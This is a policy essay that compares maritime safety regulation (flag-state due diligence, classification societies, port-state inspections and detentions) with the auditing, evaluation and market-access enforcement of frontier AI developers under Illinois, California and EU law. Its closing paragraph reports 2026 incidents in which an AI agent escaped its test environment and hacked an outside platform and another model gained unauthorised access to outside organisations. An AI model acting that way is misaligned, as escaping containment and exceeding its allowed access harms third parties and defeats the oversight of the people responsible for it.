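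Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. It requires reasonable care, so a state does not break it merely because harm occurs. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied this duty to fishing in a 2015 advisory opinion. A flag state is not automatically liable when one of its ships fishes illegally in another state's waters, but it can be liable if it failed to take the measures it should have to prevent this. Barnes similarly suggests that a flag state without effective control over its ships may be responsible under general international law.

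An article in Just Security argues that states may owe the same kind of care when they allow people to develop or deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) on their territory. The duty would extend to harm the agents cause to companies and individuals abroad. States A and B could therefore both owe a duty to State C, without any agreement on which of them is the home state.

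Suppose the model helps someone break into the hospital's computers in State C. To hold State A responsible, State C would have to show that State A knew or should have known of the danger, could have reduced it, and did not take reasonable steps. If the developer had sent State A a report warning that the model was good at such attacks, State A could hardly claim ignorance. Mandatory reports could therefore increase a government's legal exposure, which might make some governments less willing to require them.

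How far the duty covers digital harm is less certain. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts involving computers, but listed this among 11 voluntary norms. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. That description fits a chemical leak better than the theft of hospital records.

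On the other side, Just Security notes that most international rules are general enough to apply to new technology, and that the International Court of Justice has applied the law on the use of force to weapons of every kind. The international lawyer Silja Vöneky argues in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that, under human rights law, states have to protect the right to life as well as respect it, and must therefore reduce massive risks from AI even when the probability is low or unclear.

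The duty would still be hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. Due diligence also does not specify which tests a government must require or how quickly it must act, so the states could argue for years about what was reasonable.

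Lawyers could help with that part before a treaty exists. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to warnings from the industry's own leaders. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has worked this way before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, while governments were deadlocked, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which published statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections. More than 100 leading lawyers signed each statement, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, and the group plans to address AI too.

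A similar statement on frontier AI could say that a careful home state knows which developers it is responsible for, sees their test results before release, and warns other governments when it learns of a serious danger. No state would have to follow it, but a government that did none of these things would find it harder to claim after an accident that it had taken reasonable care.

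## Private inspectors: classification societies and AI auditors

A home state that takes its duties seriously has to examine its developers, which requires more specialists than most governments employ. Flag states have the same problem with ships, so they delegate much of the work to classification societies, which are private bodies paid by shipowners. US states are now building a similar market in private AI audits. Shipping has stricter rules for its inspectors, partly because two tankers with valid certificates broke up off France and Spain.

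### From design approval to loss of class

In the 1760s, marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London began grading the ships that owners asked them to insure. They gave each hull a letter and its equipment a mark, with A1 as the top grade. Today a ship is normally either "in class" or out of it. According to *Classification societies* (2022), a paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), more than 50 organisations offer some kind of classification, but IACS members class over 90 per cent of the tonnage in international trade.

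A classification society publishes rules on the strength of the hull and the reliability of the engines, steering and power supply. When a yard plans a new ship, the society checks the drawings against these rules. Its surveyors visit the yard during construction, inspect steel, engines and other key components at the factories that make them, and attend the sea trials. If everything complies, the society issues a class certificate.

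Surveys then follow a five-year cycle. Surveyors visit every year, look more closely about halfway through, and carry out a renewal survey at the end. The renewal survey can take several weeks, usually with the ship out of the water for part of it, and may include ultrasonic measurements of the steel's remaining thickness. An annual survey may take only a few hours. The surveyor checks a sample of the structure, and the owner must report any damage that occurs between visits.

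If a surveyor finds a serious defect, the society sets a "condition of class", such as a repair the owner must complete by a certain date. The society can suspend the ship's class if the owner misses that date, and suspension is automatic if the owner misses an annual survey. After six months of suspension, the society withdraws class. It also tells the flag state, which generally then invalidates the ship's construction and equipment certificates. The society can therefore stop a ship from trading without going to court.

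According to IACS, a class certificate shows only that a ship complied with the society's rules and is not a warranty of safety. The society has no control over the crew or the maintenance between surveys. An annual AI audit would have a similar weakness, probably a worse one because developers replace their models so quickly.

### Acting for the flag state

Classification begins as a private arrangement between a shipowner and a classification society. The safety certificates that SOLAS requires are official documents, and the flag state is responsible for them, but it can authorise a society to survey ships and issue the certificates on its behalf. A society with this authority is called a "recognised organisation".

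The IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013) sets the terms on which a flag state may authorise a classification society to act for it. The flag state must first confirm that the society is competent, and must not give it work beyond its abilities. The flag state must also tell the IMO which societies it has authorised and what they may do. The society must use its own trained surveyors for nearly all the work and give the flag state information about the ships it certifies. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, signs a formal agreement with each society that acts for the United Kingdom.

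The arrangement works well across borders. IACS says about 100 flag administrations have accepted its members as meeting the IMO's requirements. A surveyor in Singapore can inspect a Panamanian ship and a Norwegian one on the same day if both governments have authorised the surveyor's society.

But the code is weaker on supervision. Its requirements for societies and for authorising them have been mandatory since 2015, while its third part, on how flag states should oversee the societies afterwards, is only guidance. The governments that most need to delegate, because they have no surveyors of their own, are also the least able to tell whether a society is doing a good job.

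### The owner pays and can leave

Suppose a classification society tells a shipowner to replace $3 million of corroded steel, and the owner thinks a competing society would accept $1 million of repairs. Switching could save the owner $2 million, and the first society would lose its fees for the rest of the ship's life. A surveyor who knows that the client might leave has a reason to pass a borderline plate, even if nobody offers a bribe.

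To limit the conflict of interest, IMO bars a recognised organisation from designing, building, owning or maintaining the ships it certifies. The organisation also may not be "substantially dependent on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue". A society with thousands of ships from hundreds of owners can withstand losing one owner's business.

The code also makes it harder for an owner to escape a critical surveyor by moving a ship to another society. The old society must hand over the ship's file, including details of any overdue surveys and repairs. The new society cannot issue certificates until the owner has completed this work as the old society specified, and it must then report back within a month. Societies must also agree on special precautions for ships aged 15 or more.

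An owner can still switch societies before a repair is overdue, or before the next survey finds a problem. The file also contains only what earlier surveys found, so the new society does not learn about corrosion that the old one missed.

### The Erika and the Prestige

The Erika was 24 years old when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The year before, its owner had switched classification societies, from the French Bureau Veritas to the Italian RINA. RINA also acted for Malta, the flag state, so Malta was relying on an inspector that the owner chose and paid.

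In November 1999 a RINA surveyor noted corrosion in the Erika's ballast tanks and put off a closer examination until January, but the ship sank before then. A Paris court found in 2008 that RINA had been negligent in renewing the ship's certificate and fined it €175,000. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

The Prestige was 26 years old and also in class when its hull failed in a storm in November 2002. The American Bureau of Shipping had completed its five-year survey in China in 2001 and an annual survey in Dubai about six months before the accident. Roughly 63,000 tonnes of oil escaped. The Spanish authorities were also at fault, since they had ordered the damaged ship out to sea instead of giving it shelter. Spain sued the society in New York and lost in 2012, when an appeals court found too little evidence that the society had been reckless.

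The EU has regulated classification societies since 1994 and tightened the rules in 2001, after the tanker Erika sank, and again in 2009. A member state may now delegate ship inspections only to societies that the European Commission has recognised. The Commission reassesses each one at least every two years, can fine it up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from this work, and can withdraw recognition. The societies also had to set up an independent body to check their quality systems.

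Performance lists address the incentive more directly. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, through which European countries and Canada coordinate port inspections, publishes a yearly ranking of recognised organisations based on the detentions for which each society was partly responsible over three years. A ship certified by a poor performer has a higher risk rating, so inspectors visit it more often. Losses in port may therefore offset any money an owner saves on repairs by picking a lenient society.

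Large tanker spills fell from nearly eight a year in the 1990s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an organisation that advises on oil spills. Double hulls replaced single hulls over the same period and port inspections improved, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from better supervision of classification societies. Still, the EU kept private inspection after both disasters and put a public supervisor above it. That arrangement is probably the more realistic model for AI too.

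### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires an annual audit from 2028, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Levi and colleagues note that a developer that skips the audit faces the law's ordinary penalties.

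The auditor has a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying or even note-taking. These restrictions make sense for model weights and details of dangerous capabilities. They could also make it harder for the auditor to defend a critical finding later, because the evidence stays with the developer.

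The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, and the law gives the two offices no clear right to the full report. By contrast, the IMO's code entitles a flag state to the information behind the certificates.

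The audit also covers less than a ship survey. A classification society checks a ship against rules it wrote, while the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the developer's own safety framework, which may be weak. If the auditor finds problems, it has no certificate to suspend, and the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. This is good advice for a company that wants to comply, but a less scrupulous company could use trial audits to find the most lenient auditor.

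### California's registry and standards commission

California has regulated AI auditors but has not created a new duty to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, and Senate Bill 813 covers how outside organisations verify that AI systems comply with state law.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, starting in January 2029. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area at the client within the past 12 months.

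The law is looser about auditors going to work for the developers they audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

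To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any accreditations, the standards it uses and a description of up to 500 words. Registration does not test competence, and the state's website must say that it is not an endorsement. The auditor's report must list anything the auditor could not examine, including gaps in access. That list would be valuable to a regulator that saw it, but the report goes to the client. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

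SB 813 could fill part of the competence gap. The California State Assembly's analysis, written before the bill passed, describes a new commission that would publish minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for advanced safety. The commission would also set criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or ending their registration. This would resemble the recognition of classification societies much more closely than a registry does.

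### Evaluators without an audit fee

METR, which produced the time-horizon measurements, and the UK AI Security Institute do not depend on fees from the companies they assess. METR is a non-profit that relies on donations. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free model access and computing credits. British taxpayers fund the institute.

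Both still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and that permission can come with conditions. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and said this was not true of its other published reports. An evaluator that refuses such terms may not get access to the model.

Outside testers can get very good access when the developer cooperates. In 2025 OpenAI said it had given the British institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. An auditor who read only the company's policies would probably have missed most of these vulnerabilities.

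In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Unlike an annual visitor, an embedded evaluator could see how staff use a model before release and whether they follow the safety framework day to day. Both pledges are voluntary, and no law sets who selects the evaluators, who pays them or what they may publish.

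The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a stronger version of the same idea. It stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, where the owner cannot remove them, and limits how long each can stay at one site so that they do not become too friendly with the staff.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification society | Shipowner, or the yard during construction | Owner, from societies the flag state accepts | Plans, yard and ship | Owner and flag state; class status is public |
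| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Developer in full; state and public with redactions |
| Audit by a California registrant, from 2029 | Normally the client | Normally the client | As the client allows; the report lists gaps | Client |
| Embedded evaluators | Not set by law | Not set by law | Inside the company, by agreement | Not set by law |
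| METR | Donors | METR and developer, by agreement | Varies; can include unreleased models | Developer; METR publishes many reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Institute and developer, by agreement | Can include models with safeguards removed | Developer and government; some results are public |

### What AI auditing still lacks

The biggest gap is that a developer can replace an auditor that criticizes it. Illinois requires an audit every year but does not require the developer to keep the same auditor, explain a change, or ensure that unresolved findings are passed to the new one. Legislators could copy the IMO's transfer rule almost word for word, requiring the old auditor to hand over its file and barring the new one from giving a clean report until the developer has dealt with everything overdue. They could also borrow from American securities law, which makes listed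 companies disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

These rules would not stop auditors from depending on their clients' fees, and that dependence could be worse in AI than in shipping. Six companies signed the White House accord in September. If three specialist auditors shared them equally, each auditor would have two clients and get half its income from this work from each. More competition would make each auditor more dependent. Large accounting firms have plenty of other income but less expertise in frontier models. Illinois could instead appoint the auditors and recover the cost from developers. It can already divide the law's administrative costs among developers, but it would need a new law to choose their auditors.

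**Accreditation** will take longer. Someone has to test whether an auditor can find a dangerous capability or a weakness in a company's security, and California's commission may be the first public body to try. The commission should not let established auditors alone decide who is admitted. The European Commission once investigated whether IACS, the classification societies' association, was shutting out competitors. IACS responded with the commitments in its *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification*, which include a formal process for new applicants.

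Mutual recognition of AI audits across borders hardly exists. A classification society can act for dozens of flag states because they share the same treaties, while an Illinois auditor assesses a developer against Illinois law. A regulator in Brussels or Seoul could read the published report, but would not have to accept it and might find important parts redacted. Governments could start by agreeing on what an audit must examine and exchanging full reports confidentially, before trying to agree on what counts as a pass.

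The rules on auditors' liability are also limited. In Illinois the penalties fall on the developer, and a California auditor who breaks the rules risks removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general. In the EU, a flag state that has to pay for an accident can recover some of the money from a negligent classification society. The society's liability for ordinary negligence can be capped, but at no less than €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. Those sums are small compared with the cost of a major oil spill. But unlimited liability could drive competent auditors out of a market that has very few of them.

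Before its first audits in 2028, Illinois could pass a short amendment that gives the state the full audit reports and requires developers to explain a change of auditor. Neither measure depends on better tests or a treaty, so the state could adopt both before the other problems are solved.

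## Port-state control: how foreign ships are inspected and detained

A port state can carry out its own inspection of a foreign ship, so it does not have to trust the flag state or the classification society that the owner pays. State C's officials can board State B's corroded tanker once it docks in State C, though they could not do so on the high seas.

### The legal basis and the Amoco Cadiz

A state can set conditions for entering its ports, and the treaties mostly govern how its inspectors use this power. Under SOLAS, inspectors must accept a ship's valid certificates unless they have "clear grounds" for believing that the ship or its equipment does not substantially match them. If the ship or its equipment fails this test, inspectors must stop the ship from sailing until it can leave without danger to itself or the people on board. UNCLOS adds a similar duty for unseaworthy ships that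 threaten the marine environment.

European authorities began to coordinate these inspections in the late 1970s. They first agreed on a memorandum in The Hague that dealt mainly with living and working conditions on ships. In March 1978, just before it was due to take effect, the supertanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. According to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, an account from the international ports' association IAPH, the public outcry led governments to write a broader agreement that also covered safety and pollution. Fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) in January 1982.

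The Paris MoU now has 27 active members, covering most of coastal Europe plus Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. The members are maritime authorities, which join voluntarily, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. They must first meet criteria such as ratifying the relevant conventions and employing enough trained inspectors. EU law makes much of the system compulsory for EU countries.

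The preamble to the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Centre for International Law, 2019) mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. A port that inspected ships more strictly than its neighbours could lose trade to them.

Other regions have set up similar arrangements. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* counts nine regional agreements, including the Tokyo MOU itself, which took effect in 1994 and has 22 full members. The United States Coast Guard runs a separate programme.

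### No more favourable treatment

The rule of "no more favourable treatment" removes most of the advantage a state could give its shipowners by staying out of a treaty. When Paris MoU authorities apply a convention, they must not treat ships from states that have not joined it better than ships from states that have. SOLAS's 1978 protocol and MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, contain the same rule.

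Suppose State C has joined the convention on ballast water, which ships carry to stay stable, and State B has not. A tanker from State B may have no certificate under the convention, so State C's inspectors examine its equipment and records directly. If these fall short, State C can act as it would against a ship from a member state. State B has no obligations under the convention, but the tanker's owner must meet the standard to trade with State C.

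However, under the memorandum, each port state's authority applies only the conventions that state has joined and the amendments it has accepted. If State C had also stayed out of the ballast water convention, its inspectors could not use the memorandum to enforce that convention against any ship.

### Choosing which ships to inspect

Suppose State C belongs to the Paris MoU and the tanker is 20 years old. Before it arrives, inspectors can look up its risk profile in THETIS, a database run by the European Maritime Safety Agency. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, the system recalculates every profile overnight, using facts about the ship and its inspection history over the past 36 months. Bad results on the managing company's other ships also count, so they can raise the tanker's risk by the next morning.

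A ship with five or more points is high-risk, according to BIMCO's *The Inspection Regime on Paris MOU* (2018). The tanker has five: two for its type, one for being more than 12 years old, and two because State B is in one of the worse bands of the Paris MoU's blacklist of flags. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* shows that a poorly performing company would add two points, and two or more detentions in the past 36 months would add one.

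A ship's risk profile determines how often it is inspected. Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets the interval at 5 to 6 months for a high-risk ship, 10 to 12 for a standard-risk ship and 24 to 36 for a low-risk ship. The port state may inspect the ship during that window and must inspect it once the window has closed. The tanker is high-risk and was last inspected seven months ago, so State C must inspect it.

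Some events, such as a pilot's report of obvious irregularities, allow the port state to inspect a ship early, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*. More serious problems require it to do so.

### From the certificates to the repair yard

In an ordinary inspection, the inspector starts by checking the certificates and walking around the ship. An expired certificate, visible damage to the hull or a crew that cannot carry out a fire drill gives the inspector clear grounds for a more detailed inspection. A high-risk ship due for its regular inspection gets an expanded one even without such grounds, covering a set list of risk areas. On an oil tanker these include a ballast tank, where State C's inspectors find the corroded steel.

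The inspectors record each failing as a deficiency. If a less serious deficiency cannot be fixed on the spot, the owner can often fix it at a later port. But if a deficiency is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, State C must normally ensure that the owner removes the hazard before the ship goes to sea. The corroded hull is clearly hazardous, so State C detains the tanker and notifies State B and the classification society that issued the certificates.

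If no local yard can replace the steel, State C may let the tanker sail to the nearest suitable one. It can first require measurements of the steel's thickness to make sure the tanker can survive the trip. State C does not release the tanker until the owner has paid for the inspection or provided a guarantee of payment. An appeal does not suspend the detention, and an owner who claims that the delay was unjustified has to prove it.

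The memorandum treats accidental damage more leniently. If the master reports the damage before entering port or immediately after it happens, and the owner is repairing it properly, the authority does not issue a detention order. Detaining the ship in these cases might give masters a reason to hide damage.

Detention costs the owner the price of the repair as well as the lost income. If the tanker earns $30,000 a day and spends ten days in port, the owner loses $300,000, which may be much less than the cost of new steel. An owner might choose to pay a fine of that size to avoid the repair, but a detained ship cannot sail until the owner has paid for the repair.

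Repeated detentions can lead to a ban. Under the 2018 text of the memorandum, authorities should refuse entry to a ship after its third detention in 36 months if its flag is on the black list, or in 24 months if its flag is on the grey list, the middle category. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second 12. A further detention brings a ban of at least 24 months. Authorities can lift that ban only if the ship meets conditions that include having a flag on neither list and a well-performing manager.

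The Paris MoU's annual report for 2025 lists 45 bans in the three years to 2025. Of these, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to go to the agreed repair yard, and one for leaving port while under detention.

### How the Paris MoU grades flags

The Paris MoU places each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives the formulas for the two limits that separate the lists:

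Upper limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

Lower limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections, and p is the detention rate the authorities are prepared to allow, currently 7 per cent. The value of z, 1.645, sets the margin for luck at a confidence level of 95 per cent. For a flag with 1,000 inspections:

- The allowed rate gives 1,000 × 0.07 = 70 detentions.
- The margin for luck is 1.645 × √(70 × 0.93), or about 13.3.
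- The upper limit is 70 + 0.5 + 13.3, or about 84.
- The lower limit is 70 − 0.5 − 13.3, or about 56.

A flag with 90 detentions would be on the black list, one with 70 on the grey list and one with 40 on the white list. The published limits match the formula. Greece had 544 inspections, which gives limits of 48 and 28, and its 15 detentions were well below the lower limit, which put it on the white list.

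The latest lists have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. Between 2023 and 2025, ships under the ten black flags accounted for about 5 per cent of inspections but about 20 per cent of detentions. Inspectors detained ships under Cameroon's flag in 44 of 138 inspections, or nearly one in three.

A place on the white list is valuable to a registry because only ships with white-list flags can qualify as low-risk. A black-list flag, unlike a grey one, also adds points to a ship's risk profile. Over six years, a low-risk ship would have two or three regular inspections and a high-risk ship at least twelve. Owners of good ships therefore have a reason to leave a registry whose other ships keep failing inspections, and the registry loses their fees if they do.

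But the formula can place a flag with a lower detention rate on a worse list. India had one detention in 45 inspections (2.2 per cent) and is on the grey list, while Panama had 338 in 5,731 (5.9 per cent) and is on the white list. India's good result could be luck because it had so few inspections, whereas Panama had enough to show that its rate is below 7 per cent. The average for all flags is only about 4 per cent, however, so a flag can be clearly worse than average and still be on the white list.

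The Paris MoU plans to change this on 6 July 2027. According to Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, the new method for recognised organisations will be consistent with the one for flags. A detention rate below the average will count as high performance, and one at least twice the average as low. If the same categories apply to flags, Panama would not qualify as high performance on its current record, nor would Liberia at 4.4 per cent. The ship risk profile will also include new environmental criteria (Paris MoU, 2026).

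### Inspections and detentions in 2025

| | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found deficiencies | 9,879 (60%) | 23,230 (65%) |
| Deficiencies | 51,797 | 90,168 |
| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detention rate | 4.18% | 3.53% |
| Detention rate in 2019 | 2.99% | 3.13% |

Fire safety was the largest category of deficiencies in both regions. Tokyo MOU members inspected about two-thirds of the roughly 30,000 ships that visited their ports during the year, so a ship that trades regularly in the region is unlikely to avoid inspection for long.

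The detention rate in both regions is higher than before the pandemic. The Paris MoU found no single area of regulation behind the increase in its region and warned that shipping standards may be slipping. A higher rate could also mean that inspectors have become stricter or better at choosing which ships to board, so the rate alone cannot show whether ships are getting safer.

### Whether inspections make ships safer

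The Tokyo MOU says its work has helped eliminate substandard ships, citing a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. The correlation is weak evidence, because newer ships could lower both rates even if inspections had no effect.

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) used a better test in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*. They compared results from one inspection to the next, using Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and allowing for factors such as a ship's age, type and flag. Ships had about 63 per cent fewer deficiencies after an inspection. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, since a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection will often be closer to normal at the next. Owners may also have repaired only what the inspectors recorded.

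Accidents matter more than deficiencies, but the effect of inspections on them is harder to study because inspectors deliberately choose risky ships. A simple comparison could make it look as if inspections caused accidents. *Econometric Analysis on the Effect of Port State Control Inspections on the Probability of Casualty* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) combined more than 180,000 inspections from several regions with casualty records and adjusted for differences between ships. It estimated that an inspection reduced the probability of a very serious casualty by roughly 5 per cent.

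That is much smaller than the Swedish effect on deficiencies, but the two results are compatible because many deficiencies would never cause an accident, and many accidents result from navigation mistakes that a port inspector cannot prevent. The adjustment covers only differences that appear in the data, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Inspections probably make ships safer, but the evidence that they get owners to fix defects is stronger than the evidence that they prevent disasters.

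### Uneven inspections and bribery

Two inspectors can reach different conclusions about the same ship. Kühl (2026), in *Ensuring consistency in PSCO qualification schemes*, writes for marine insurers that a missing document is a largely objective deficiency, whereas identifying "serious deterioration" takes professional judgement. Graziano, Cariou and colleagues (2018), in *Port State Control Inspections in the European Union*, found that differences between member states persisted despite shared rules and training, and that the number and professional background of the inspectors affected the results.

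Detention rates also vary between regions. Ships flagged in France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all had rates below 2 per cent in Paris MoU ports in 2025. In Tokyo MOU ports, all four flags had rates above the regional average of 3.53 per cent. In the Black Sea region, the average for all flags was 6.78 per cent, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. An owner could reasonably suspect that some inspectors are stricter, but these figures do not prove it, because different ships visit each region.

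The IMO's member states are revising the qualification requirements for inspectors as part of new procedures planned for January 2028, according to Lloyd's Register's *III 12 summary report* (2026). Better training would help with honest disagreements, but not with corruption.

An inspector who can detain ships can demand a bribe from the master of a safe ship or accept one to ignore a hazard. The Paris MoU bars inspectors from having a commercial interest in the port or the ship, and from working for classification societies. It also publishes each ship's inspection results, so a suspicious pattern may show up later.

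The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network, an industry group, collects anonymous reports of demands for payment in ports. The reports are more likely to reveal extortion than bribes that both sides wanted, because a master who paid to get a dangerous ship through an inspection has no reason to tell anyone. Nobody has a good count of such bribes.

### Lenient ports and ships that stay away

An owner may also look for ports with lenient inspectors. The cargo usually determines where a ship goes, but an owner can choose which cargoes to accept. The Paris MoU makes this harder within its region, because its members share inspection records and a ban covers all their ports. The owner of a banned ship can still look for cargoes in another region.

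Shared databases could help authorities in Asia recognise a ship that has been inspected elsewhere. The Tokyo MOU has links to the databases of five other regional agreements, but its link to THETIS, the Paris MoU's database, is temporarily suspended. An inspector in Asia can still look up a ship on the Paris MoU's public website, though that takes an extra step.

The Tokyo MOU publishes a monthly list of ships detained three or more times in the previous 12 months. In 2025, 52 different ships appeared on it. Even after two detentions, their owners evidently did not think it was worth maintaining the ships properly.

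Some ships, including many tankers in the shadow fleet, pass through the coastal waters of Paris MoU members without calling at a port. They do not appear in the region's detention figures, so if the worst ships stopped calling at ports in the region, the detention rate could fall while the danger to nearby coasts stayed the same.

At their 2026 meeting, the Paris MoU's members discussed this problem and called for countries to cooperate more and share more information, according to Maritime Professional. They also agreed to develop guidance for inspectors about ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. A warning about a dangerous tanker can help the next port state if that state is willing to detain it.

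## Market access as a means of enforcement against AI developers

A port inspector can detain a dangerous ship, but an AI model reaches its users over the internet. The closest equivalent for a country where the model is sold is to cut the developer off from customers there. The EU has had the legal power to seek this since August 2026, but so far it has only asked questions. Market access also works best as a control on products, but the best-known incidents of 2026 involved models that developers were still testing.

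### Six places to stop a model

Suppose State C wants proof that the company in State A has tested its model. It could demand that proof at several points:

| Checkpoint | Who controls it | What officials can inspect | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to users | Developer and its resellers | Contracts, published documents and the finished product | Leave the market, while users connect through services that hide their location |
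| Programming interface (API) | Developer | The model's answers and refusals | Offer State C a more restricted version than other countries get |
| Cloud hosting | Cloud company | Which models it hosts and who buys them | Serve State C from computers abroad |
| App stores | Mainly Apple and Google | The app and the company behind it | Offer the same service on a website |
| Public procurement | The government that is buying | Anything the contract specifies | Not bid |
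| Chip supply | Chip companies and governments that license exports | Buyers, quantities and sometimes locations | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use domestic ones |

An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Officials who buy API access see only the version on sale, and they need the developer's help to examine the weights or the records of earlier tests.

Removing an app from app stores does not cut off all access to it. In January 2025 the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores as Italy's data-protection authority took action against it, but people who had already installed the app could keep using it. The European Commission has since put pressure on app stores over "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. It questioned Google Play and Apple's App Store, among others, on 2 December 2026, the day an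 EU ban on such apps took effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

A European government could ask cloud companies to refuse to host a model, but it would be asking the largest providers to act against their own interests. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. All three are American, and all three develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do.

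Public procurement allows the deepest inspection because a government can write whatever access it wants into the contract, but a developer that refuses loses only that contract.

Chip supply is the only checkpoint that comes before training. Some smaller countries have a strong position here because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. But suppliers cannot see what a buyer will train, and chips are small enough to smuggle. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

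### The EU's powers over a model

The Commission acts through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents and can end with the model's removal from the market.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

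Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the developer's answers are not enough or if its panel of independent scientists issues an alert about a systemic risk. It may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to request changes. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask the developer to:

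- comply with certain obligations under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it; or
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The clause on withdrawal omits the evaluation condition, but every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

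The Commission cannot switch off a model in a Californian data centre, so it has to rely on the developer to comply and fine it if it does not. Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing information or access at 1 per cent of turnover, but Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3 per cent, the same as for other breaches.

The AI Office is also short of specialists. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

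### From the first requests to November 2026

Commission officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents before the new powers took effect (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 31 July). An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

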